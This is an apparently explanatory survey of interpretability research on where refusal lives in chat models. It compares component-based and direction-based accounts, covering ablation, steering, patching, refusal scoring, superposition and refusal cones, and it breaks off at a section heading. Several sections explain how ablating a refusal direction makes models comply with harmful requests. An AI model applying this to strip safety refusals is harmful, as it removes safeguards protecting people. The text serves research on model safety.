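# Components and directions as accounts of where refusal lives in language models

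## The two accounts and how they are tested

A refusal is an answer in which a chat model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train chat models to decline requests for harmful material, and these refusals often contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Models also decline for reasons that have little to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests that break a safety or content policy, those beyond the model's abilities, those too vague to answer, and harmless ones that the model turns down by mistake (over-refusal). Most research on the mechanism of refusal concerns safety refusals.

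Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. Some locate refusal in parts of the network, while others locate it in a direction in the space of numbers that the network computes.

### From prompt to first answer token

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, asked a small Llama chat model how to pick a lock, and it replied that it could not assist. Before the model runs, software puts such a question in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the answer begins, and splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then converts each token into a vector, often of a few thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer's parts add their outputs.

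Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, or feed-forward layer. Attention heads copy transformed information from earlier positions to the current one. Information about locks can reach the last token of the template, where the answer starts, only through these heads. The MLP works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each with a reading vector and a writing vector. Each neuron adds a multiple of its writing vector to the residual stream. Roughly, the more strongly the stream points along the neuron's reading vector, the larger that multiple is. Heads, neurons and whole MLP layers are all components, meaning parts of the network with their own weights.

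If xₗ is the residual stream entering layer l at some position, aₗ the output of the attention heads there and mₗ the output of the MLP, then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

A later component can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding its opposite. After the last layer, the residual stream is the starting vector plus everything the components added. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "Sorry" scores higher than "Sure", the answer will most likely begin as a refusal.

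Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which stretches this path over hundreds or thousands of tokens. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tracked six of these models. They could read the harmfulness of the request from the activations throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal words came only where the visible answer starts. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that the text of the reasoning also sustains part of the refusal in the one reasoning model they studied.

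The activations are the values these vectors take during a run. A direction is a unit vector r in the same space, and the projection of an activation x onto it is the number r·x. Researchers usually find a candidate refusal direction by the difference in means. They average the activations on harmful prompts, subtract the average on harmless ones, and scale the result to length one. The candidate counts as a refusal direction if removing it lowers refusal of harmful requests and adding it causes refusal of harmless ones.

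A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone sorting the prompts first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the chat model's activations from a few active units at a time. Each unit contributes one fixed direction, called a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature has no weights of its own in the chat model. A circuit consists of components and the connections between them that together reproduce a behaviour.

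### Two claims

On the component account, identifiable parts of the model carry out refusal. If this is right, it should be possible to list the heads or neurons involved, and disabling only those should stop the model from refusing. Herring and colleagues make the most fine-grained version of the claim, describing refusal as a sparse gate made of about a thousandth of the MLP neurons.

According to the direction account, a quantity in the activations carries refusal, whichever parts of the model produced it. On a strict reading, two runs with the same projection on the refusal direction should show the same refusal behavior, even if different heads and neurons contributed to that projection.

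The claims appear compatible, since some component has to write the direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, point out that removing a direction shows that it exists and can be suppressed, but not which components wrote it. A list of heads, in turn, does not show what the heads write.

The component account of refusal goes back to *Refusal mechanisms*, a 2023 set of initial experiments that patched attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat. The best-known version of the direction account comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which reported a single refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models.

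### Removing, adding and swapping activations

Ablation means taking something out to see what changes. To ablate a component, researchers overwrite its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. The average is usually the safer choice. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, carries a warning that zeroing pushes activations outside their normal range, and a model in that state may misbehave because of the damage and not because it lacks the part in question. To ablate a direction, they subtract the activation's projection on it:

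x′ = x − (r·x) r

Everything perpendicular to r is unchanged. Steering is the opposite kind of intervention because it adds a multiple of some vector v while the model runs: x′ = x + αv.

Ablating a head removes everything the head writes, whether or not it lies along r, while ablating r throughout the network removes only what the components wrote along r. The two experiments remove different parts of the same sum, so they can give different results even if neither account is wrong.

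Activation patching needs two prompts. *Refusal mechanisms* used requests of the form "Tell me how to make a …", completed with "bomb" or "pie". The experimenter runs the model on the harmful version and saves its activations, then runs it on the harmless version and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the model now refuses the pie request, that activation was enough to cause refusal. The experimenter can also do the reverse, putting an activation from the harmless run into the harmful one.

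The results of patching depend on how the prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Swapping in activations from the Italian version of the sentence locates where the model stores the language, while swapping in activations from a sentence about the Louvre locates the recall of the landmark. By the same logic, patching between the bomb and pie prompts finds the parts of the model that respond to the dangerous object and misses any parts that both requests use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt can also change the conclusion.

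### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated

A component or direction is necessary for refusal if the model stops refusing without it, and sufficient if supplying it makes the model refuse. Researchers test necessity by ablation or by patching activations from a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one, and they test sufficiency by steering or by patching from the harmful prompt into the harmless run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. For example, each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient to turn the gate on, and the reverse is true of an OR gate.

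Suppose two heads feed a later neuron that fires if either is active. Each head is sufficient to make the neuron fire, but neither is necessary. If the neuron instead fires only when both are active, each head is necessary but neither is sufficient. Ablating heads one at a time will miss both heads in the first case, and patching them in one at a time will miss both in the second.

Real models contain something close to the "either" arrangement. When researchers ablate an important head, later components sometimes compensate, which is called self-repair. In a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution. A weak effect from ablating one component is therefore poor evidence that the component does little in the intact model.

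Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. A component late in the network already reflects everything upstream of it, so patching it can restore a behaviour computed mainly by earlier components. A sufficient set also need not be the smallest one. Siu and colleagues base their analysis on sufficiency and say that a smaller set might also work. Steering strongly enough along some direction may cause refusals through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses.

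Correlation is weaker than either property. A probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, may separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly using activations that have no influence on the answer. Weng and colleagues compared 18 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and harmfulness was already readable beforehand, so the presence of that information is not enough to make a model refuse. The difference in means is also only a correlation at first. It compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, which differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them. Only an intervention can show that the resulting direction has any effect, and even then it shows this only for the kind of prompt tested.

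### Scoring a refusal

All these experiments measure the refusal rate, the share of test prompts that the model declines, and this rate depends on who or what judges whether a response is a refusal.

The quickest score can be computed without generating a full answer. *Refusal mechanisms* subtracts the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "Sorry" at the last position of the prompt. Weng and colleagues use two lists of tokens instead, taking the log of the summed exponentials of the refusal tokens' logits and subtracting the same quantity for compliance tokens. They can compute this before and after a component adds its output to measure how much that component contributes to refusal. These scores are reliable only if the first word of the response shows whether the model will refuse. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, notes that Qwen 3 opens its reasoning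 with "Okay" whether or not it goes on to refuse, and gives an example in which Gemma 2 2B, under an adversarial prompt, announced a tutorial and then declined to provide it.

Keyword matching searches the finished answer for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used it alongside a guard model, a classifier that labels the answer safe or unsafe, because keyword matching does not measure whether an answer is coherent or harmful. Its accuracy varies widely between studies. On 401 answers that three human annotators labelled the same way, Joad and colleagues found that keyword matching was right 90.0% of the time and the WildGuard classifier 96.3%. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, checked their keyword scorer against an independent judge and found that it detected only 46 of 80 refusals and raised one false alarm. On the reasoning model that Yang and colleagues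 studied, keyword matching detected 36% of the refusals that people had marked, and a guard model detected 84%.

Interventions make this worse, because a strong one can make a model repeat itself. Herring and colleagues steered eight chat models away from refusal and scored the results by keyword. At the strongest setting, more than half of the word sequences in Qwen2.5-72B's output were repeats, and its measured refusal rate rose from 65.7% to 98.0%. Llama-3.2-3B's output was about as repetitive, but its rate fell to zero. The difference presumably depends on whether the repeated text contained a phrase on the keyword list. Khan and colleagues found that the keyword scorer's agreement with their judge dropped to 50% under the strongest steering, where broken text without a refusal phrase counted as non-refusal. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*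 (2026) warns that guard models may also misclassify meaningless output as successful steering.

The remedy is to score coherence separately. The judge model in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) first sets aside invalid answers. The one in *INSEP* (2026) judges separately whether the reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it addresses the request. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) use a separate label for broken text, and their judge agreed with human raters on 85% of answers.

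Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal even if it states a refusal and then delivers the content, while the judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) scores a disclaimer followed by the requested material as compliance. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives changing the subject a separate label, deflection. In one of its ablations, on 20 harmful prompts, formal refusals fell from 100% to 75%, while 15% of responses were deflections and 10% were neither. Counting deflections as refusals would put the new rate at 90% instead of 75%.

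People disagree about such answers too. Joad and colleagues' annotators split over a reply about bed bugs in which the model said it could not give specific pest-control advice and then offered general information. Language is another source of error. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports agreement between the judge model and a native speaker of 0.91 in Hindi and 0.56 in Telugu, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Four prompts caused most of the disagreement in Telugu.

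Any reasonable scorer should detect a drop in refusals from 90% of prompts to almost none when the model's output is still coherent. A difference of ten percentage points between two studies that used different scorers may be due only to the scoring.

### Where the accounts could come apart

The most basic question is whether the two accounts are consistent. If a refusal direction is simply the sum of several components' outputs, the components that write it should be the ones whose removal stops refusal, and it is not obvious that they are. Another question is whether a list of components or a direction better predicts the effects of an untried intervention, including its side effects. Superposition may limit both accounts. It is the storage of more features than a model has dimensions or neurons, in directions that are not quite perpendicular. If one neuron serves many features and neighbouring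 directions overlap, perhaps neither a component nor a direction isolates refusal cleanly.

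## How components make up a direction, and what superposition changes

The residual stream is a running sum, so its projection on any direction is a running sum too. Let x be the stream at the last position of the prompt, at the point where a researcher measures it. Let x₀ be its starting vector, and let o₁ to oₙ be the outputs that heads and MLP layers have added by then. The projection is

r·x = r·x₀ + r·o₁ + r·o₂ + … + r·oₙ

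Every component therefore has a share of the refusal signal, r·o, which is negative if the component writes against the direction. Each component's average output on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones gives a difference vector, and these vectors add up to the difference in means. Siu and colleagues use this to decompose a refusal direction. They take the dot product of each component's difference vector with the unscaled difference in means and divide by the squared length of the latter, so that the shares of everything upstream add up to one.

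The sum is exact for the stream but only approximate for what later components receive. Before a head or an MLP layer reads the stream, the model rescales it by its overall size. A component that writes something large and perpendicular to r therefore weakens the refusal signal that later components read, even though r·x stays the same. Researchers commonly ignore this or treat the scale as a constant. The sum also describes only a single run, since switching off one component changes the input of every component after it and may change their shares.

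### What neurons and heads write

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) explains that each neuron contributes its activation, a single number, times its writing vector w. An intervention on a neuron is therefore also an intervention along a direction. Raising the activation by δ adds δw to the residual stream, just as steering with w at strength δ would at the same place, and changes the projection on r by δ(r·w).

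The reverse does not hold. The amount that ablating r subtracts in each run depends on what all the components wrote in that run, and r need not match the writing vector of any neuron.

A neuron's effect also depends on what it reads. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that in the gated MLPs of many recent models, each neuron has two reading vectors, and its activation depends on how far the stream points along both. The neuron typically strengthens what it detects if its writing vector points the same way as its reading vectors, and weakens it if the writing vector points the opposite way. If the writing vector is perpendicular to both reading vectors, the neuron adds something different from what it detects. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) cites earlier work which found that most of the frequently active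 neurons in the GPT-2 and Pythia models wrote nearly the opposite of what they read. Such a neuron, if it read along r, would partly undo any push along r.

Attention heads have a similar structure. A head gives each earlier position j a weight Aⱼ, multiplies the stream there by a fixed matrix W, and adds up the results. Its share of the refusal signal is

r·(Σⱼ Aⱼ W xⱼ) = Σⱼ Aⱼ (Wᵀr)·xⱼ

Yin, Han and Li (2026) use this identity in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* to trace a refusal direction back through the heads. The vector Wᵀr is the direction that a given head turns into refusal. If the positions the head attends to contain a lot of Wᵀr, the head writes a lot of r.

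The identity treats the attention weights as fixed, although they also depend on the stream. This omission seems to matter little for steering. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) held all attention scores fixed while steering refusal in three model families, and the steering lost only 8.83% of its performance.

### A worked example

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Four components write to the stream. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that harmless prompts have an average projection of zero onto r, that removing a component means resetting its output to its harmless average, and that removing one component does not change the outputs of the others.

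| Component | Harmful-minus-harmless output | Projection on r | Total left without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Head B | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 3.0 |
| Neuron C | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| MLP D | (−0.3, 0.6) | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Sum | (1.8, 2.4) | 3.0 | |

Head A's projection, for example, is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. The outputs add up to (1.8, 2.4), which is 3r, so the difference in means would also give the direction r.

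If the model refuses whenever the projection is at least 0.8, it still refuses after head A is removed, because 1.0 remains. A researcher who measured only the refusal rate would record no effect, although A wrote two thirds of the signal. Removing the direction r leaves 0, and refusal stops. The null result for A and the strong result for r are therefore compatible. No single component in the table is necessary for refusal, but removing A together with either C or D stops it. In a real model, self-repair can make the null result even more likely. A continuous score, such as the difference between the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure", would probably have shown the loss of A.

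Head B is the opposite case. Its output differs more between harmful and harmless prompts than neuron C's does (a length of 1.0 against 0.81), so a probe on B would separate the two kinds of prompt easily, but none of that difference lies along r. B still affects which direction the researcher finds, because without it the difference in means would be (1.0, 3.0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with r. A component's share depends on the direction the researcher chose.

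Neuron C shows how the two kinds of ablation differ in their side effects. Suppose its writing vector is (0.05, 0.4) and its activation is 2 higher on harmful prompts. Undoing that increase lowers the projection onto r by 0.7, but it also removes (−0.32, 0.24), the part of the neuron's added output that is perpendicular to r. Ablating r would leave that part in place.

### Superposition

With two dimensions and four components, it is easy to see which component writes what. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions and, according to the superposition hypothesis, many more features than dimensions.

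Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how superposition can arise in very small networks. They generated artificial features and trained a network to compress them into a narrow layer and then recover them. In one case, five features of unequal importance had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, on perpendicular axes, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

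Superposition involves a trade-off. Storing another feature improves the reconstruction, but features whose directions Wᵢ and Wⱼ are not perpendicular interfere with each other's readings. In a purely linear network, this penalty grows with (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², and the benefit of an extra feature never exceeds it. The networks that showed superposition ended in a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias before it removes small positive interference. The remaining interference occurs mostly when several overlapping features are active at once, which is rare if each feature is rarely active.

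High-dimensional geometry also helps. A space of n dimensions can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

A neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie on perpendicular axes, with one neuron per axis, and the features are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features are still perpendicular. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, superposition requires that the feature directions overlap and that some decoder can still read the features back. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their own results would carry over to real networks. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still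 describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

### Which axes are special

Elhage and colleagues use the idea of a privileged basis, a set of coordinate axes that the architecture makes special, to explain why individual neurons may be worth studying despite the rotation example. In principle, the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate every vector in it, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The stream's 17th coordinate is therefore no more meaningful than any other direction. The hidden units of an MLP do have a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately and a rotation would change the result. This encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

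The component account has natural units, down to the single neuron, while researchers have to find the direction account's axes from data, using the difference in means or sparse autoencoders.

Siu and colleagues report that the residual stream may have special axes in practice. They kept only the largest coordinates of each refusal direction, enough to make up 95% of its squared length, which took between 51% and 54% of the coordinates. A random direction with normally distributed coordinates needs about 55%, so the count by itself is no evidence that refusal directions align with special axes. Intervening with only the kept coordinates, and masking the rest, was about as effective as using the whole direction. As a control, they rotated the direction at random without rotating the activations, and the masked intervention then did almost nothing. But the rotation produces an arbitrary new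 direction, and removing it would probably do little even without a mask.

Cheng and colleagues could drop up to 85–96% of the coordinates of their refusal steering vectors and keep most of the performance. This result is harder to attribute to chance, although a vector that is stronger than necessary can lose much of its length before the model's behaviour changes.

### Interference

If features overlap, any intervention along r also moves its neighbours, and the size of the movement follows from the definitions of steering and ablation. Let u be the unit vector along which some later component reads another feature, and let c = u·r be the cosine between the two. Steering by strength s gives

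u·(x + s r) = u·x + s c

and ablating r gives

u·(x − (r·x) r) = u·x − c (r·x)

Steering adds s times c to the other feature's reading on every prompt, while ablation subtracts c times the prompt's existing projection onto r. If c is 0.2 and harmful prompts have a projection of 3.0 while harmless ones have none, ablating r lowers the reading by 0.6 on harmful prompts and leaves it unchanged on harmless ones. Adding 3.0 units of r to harmless prompts raises the reading by 0.6 on all of them. Under this simple model, steering should disturb ordinary requests more than ablation does, though ablation also disturbs them if their projection is far from zero.

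These are shifts in what a later component reads, and a threshold in that component may filter them out. A small push can then have no side effect while a somewhat larger one has a visible effect. Many small overlaps can also add up. Shi and colleagues point out that c depends on the vector a component reads with, which may differ from the direction in which the model stores the feature. Training can therefore reduce interference without making the stored features less crowded.

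A lower bound from Shi and colleagues helps estimate c. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, the total squared overlap is at least d(d − m)/m. Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions reach this minimum, which is 7.5. If the overlap is spread evenly over all pairs, the bound never requires a squared cosine above 1/m. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, that is a cosine of about 0.016, which would make most side effects negligible.

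Overlaps between related concepts are much larger. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 directions from pairs of opposites such as kind and cruel, using the vectors that Gemma 3 models assign to words before the first layer. Many pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The pattern closely matched the correlations between people's ratings of the same words.

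Kozlowski and colleagues then tested the s times c prediction by moving a word's vector along one direction and asking the model about the word's position on another. Moving "winter" towards beautiful, for instance, also made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine, reaching about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of directions in the smallest model. Forcing the directions apart reduced such effects in earlier work, but in Kozlowski and colleagues' test the same transformation made the model's word positions agree about 20% less with human ratings. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to deeper representations, for a small set of features.

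None of this work concerns refusal, but it suggests that the neighbouring directions most likely to move with a refusal direction are those related in meaning, perhaps danger or caution. The random crowding people usually associate with superposition may matter less.

### What overlap does to each account

Ablating a neuron that has several meanings removes all of them, which is a problem for the component account. If refusal stops, the model may have lost other information that refusal depended on. A neuron can also detect a feature very clearly and still matter little. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which ablating a neuron that responds to French text raised the prediction error on such text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

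A related problem is that many attention heads may write the same feature. If ten heads that each contribute 0.3 replaced the four components in the worked example, the total would again be 3.0, but a researcher would have to remove eight of them before the projection fell below 0.8. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore identify none of them.

Even a component that contributes a clear share of the signal may do so by accident. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies small models in which the connection between two features mixes wiring that the model uses with by-products of overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, the useful wiring and the by-products were similar in size for one feature of a small language model, so no cut-off could separate them. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability research,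 split a one-layer model's prediction into the contributions of separate paths. Here too, the numbers did not show which contributions the model used and which were noise that it tolerated. MLP D's 0.3 in the example could be a contribution that the model uses or such noise.

The direction account has its own version of the problem. If each feature j has direction wⱼ and is stronger on harmful prompts by Δⱼ on average, the difference in means is

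Δ₁w₁ + Δ₂w₂ + …

and it includes every feature on which the two sets of prompts differ. Suppose harmful prompts contain 2 more units of a refusal feature and 1 more unit of a perpendicular feature for the topic of weapons. The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.89 with refusal and 0.45 with weapons. Ablating it would remove most of the refusal feature along with some of what the model had registered about the topic. Two prompts could also have the same projection for different reasons, one because of refusal and the other because of weapons.

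The apparently single refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT contains at least two components. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* describes two groups of SAE features that are both aligned with this direction. On the same ordinary prompts, strengthening one group produced language about content safety, while strengthening the other produced deflections. Their influence also began at different depths in the network. Late in the network, ablating the content-safety group changed the form of the answer from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that a request or a substance was dangerous.

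Differences in means can still be useful. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-2 small had to work out which of two people receives an object. Earlier research had identified the relevant attributes of each sentence, so the experimenters could calculate a separate mean difference for each attribute. Rebuilding the activations from these vectors preserved the behaviour, removing them destroyed it, and exchanging a couple of them had the same effect as swapping in another sentence's activations. The method worked because the experimenters knew what varied between the sentences, whereas harmful and harmless prompts from standard collections differ in many ways that nobody has listed.

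### Sparse circuits of neurons

Results on superposition led many researchers to stop using individual neurons as the unit of analysis. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on subject–verb agreement, in which about 100 SAE features explained most of a small model's behaviour, while explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that such comparisons should have counted the activations of the MLP's hidden units. Earlier work had counted the coordinates of the MLP's output, which is a vector in the residual stream and has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B openings such as "The parents" and "The parent" and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form. For each circuit size, they let the highest-ranked neurons (the circuit) run normally and fixed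 all other neurons at their average values. They then fixed the circuit and let the other neurons run. If the circuit is perfect, the first test preserves the whole preference and the second removes it.

Circuits of activations were about a hundredth the size of circuits of output coordinates. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, matching SAE features.

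Some of these neurons had recognisable functions. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, while suppressing the "state" group did not change the top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one particular neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

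This weakens the argument that superposition rules out short lists of neurons, and makes it easier to believe Herring and colleagues' claim that refusal depends on about a thousandth of the MLP neurons. But Arora and colleagues did not test refusal, and choosing between "is" and "are" is a much simpler behaviour that shows up in one word. They also left attention running as usual, so their neuron circuits do not show whether a few attention heads would suffice. Even if a task needs only two hundred neurons, each of them may also serve a dozen other tasks.

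A sparse circuit is also consistent with the direction account. Each of two hundred neurons adds a multiple of its writing vector to the residual stream, and the sum has a direction.

### When the accounts would contradict each other

The accounts conflict only if they predict different behaviour for the same run. Suppose head A in the worked example is switched off and something else brings the projection back to 3.0. The strict direction account predicts that the model will refuse as before, while a strict component account, in which A supplies something no other part can, predicts that it will not.

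A list of named components and a direction measured downstream of them should pass four tests if both describe the same mechanism:

1. Ablate the named components and measure the projection. It should fall.
2. Keep them ablated, add back the missing amount of r, and see whether the model refuses. Refusal should return.
3. Let the components run, but remove r from their outputs only. Refusal should fall about as far as it does when r is removed everywhere.
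4. Remove r from the outputs of all the other upstream components instead. Refusal should hardly change.

If refusal stops while the projection stays the same, the components act through something other than r. This applies only to components upstream of the measurement. A later MLP layer that uses r to produce the word "Sorry" could be essential to refusal, but ablating it would not change the earlier projection, and the two accounts would not conflict.

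The most direct test of a contradiction between the two accounts is to ablate the components, then add back as much of r as the ablation removed. If the projection returns to its old value but the model still complies, the components must also have written something else that refusal needs, so the projection alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses. If the model refuses again, the direction accounts for what the ablated components contributed to refusal.

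The other two tests concern the list of components. In the worked example, head A alone is not a sufficient list, because removing r from it leaves a projection of 1.0. A and C pass, because removing r from both leaves 0.3, while removing it from B and D instead leaves 2.7. But A and D also pass, so the tests can confirm that a list is adequate but not that it is the only adequate one.

Siu and colleagues carried out the last two tests on four models. Removing the direction from the outputs of 28–48% of the upstream attention and MLP layers had 88–101% of the effect of removing it from the stream. They measured this effect on new prompts, but they had selected the components for having it, so the result for the excluded components is more informative. Removing the direction from the excluded components' outputs led to harmful answers on only 1.6% of harmful prompts in Gemma2-2B and 3.3% in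 Phi4-Mini, but on 17.8% in Mistral-Small and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. The excluded components in the last two models evidently carry some of the refusal signal too. When Siu and colleagues broke ties in their selection procedure at random, the list of selected components changed from run to run, but a core of 8 to 12 stayed on it.

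## What happens when directions are removed or added

### One direction in 13 models

Most later work on refusal directions builds on the 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, on N harmful and M harmless prompts. At a given layer and token position, the difference in means is

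v = (1/N) Σ x(harmful prompt) − (1/M) Σ x(harmless prompt)

Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept one per model. They chose it for its effect on refusal and excluded candidates that changed ordinary answers too much. Scaling the chosen direction to length one gives r.

To remove the direction, they applied x′ = x − (r·x) r at every layer and token position. If they had done this at only one layer, a later component could have written r back into the stream. To add the direction, they added v only at the layer it came from. Since v is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, adding it shifts the harmless average to the harmful average.

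Without intervention, the models refused most of the harmful test requests and answered the harmless ones. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in all 13 models. A guard model labelled many of the new answers unsafe, so the models were often complying with the requests rather than failing in some other way. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

Removing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, but accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse. The small effect elsewhere makes sense because most harmless prompts had a projection near zero onto that direction, so ablation had little to remove.

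The "single direction" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper means that one direction per model was enough to control refusal. They selected it from many candidates and did not rule out that the others also affect refusal. They called it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and left open what it represents.

The result has held up across languages but not equally well in every model. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that directions from one language in which a model had safety training also worked in the others. An informal replication, *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs*, found one dominant direction in a small Qwen model. But in Llama-3.2-1B, the best candidate reached a compliance score of only about 21%, and directions from distant layers had little in common.

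### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of taking the difference in means. They started from a random vector, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the vector step by step to reduce three penalties. The first is high if the model still refuses harmful requests after the vector is removed, the second if adding the vector doesn't make the model refuse harmless requests, and the third if removing the vector changes the model's answers to harmless requests.

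The third penalty reduced the side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 52.8 with the difference in means removed, and 56.7 with the trained direction removed. Across seven models, the trained directions reduced the drop in TruthfulQA score by 40% on average. Some of the damage therefore came from other things in the difference in means, not from the loss of refusal.

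Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They trained a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to bₙ so that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

would work as a refusal direction. Such a region is called a cone. In two dimensions it is a quarter of a plane. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

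A cone can be consistent with a single refusal signal. Suppose refusal depends on one reading along w, the direction halfway between b₁ and b₂, and a harmful prompt has a projection of 2 on each of them. The reading w·x is then 2.83. Removing either b₁ or b₂ alone lowers it to 1.41. If the model refuses whenever the reading is above 2, removing either direction stops refusal, and adding enough of either causes it. With n such directions, removing one lowers the reading by only 1/n of its value, so the effect should weaken in larger cones and at their edges, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

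Testing whether the directions act through one another gives better evidence for several mechanisms. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v leaves r·x unchanged at that point in the network. But a later neuron may read along v and write along r, and it will write less along r if v is removed. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and measured the cosine between the activations and each direction on 128 harmful prompts. Removing either direction reduced the activations' cosine with the other in later layers.

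They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer examined. When they added a penalty for violating this condition, they found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Removing any one of them affected refusal much more than removing a random direction, although directions found later in the search had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they removed more of these directions together, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

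These additive gains suggest that the directions capture different contributions to refusal, but they do not show that the contributions stay separate until the answer. Two signals can be independent in this sense and still feed the same later component, as b₁ and b₂ would in the example above if no layer connected them. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions on the same target answers, generated with the difference in means, and they note that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. They did check whether the first independent direction was an artefact that no prompt could influence, and found that changes to the input text could make the activations express it less.

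### Harmfulness and refusal

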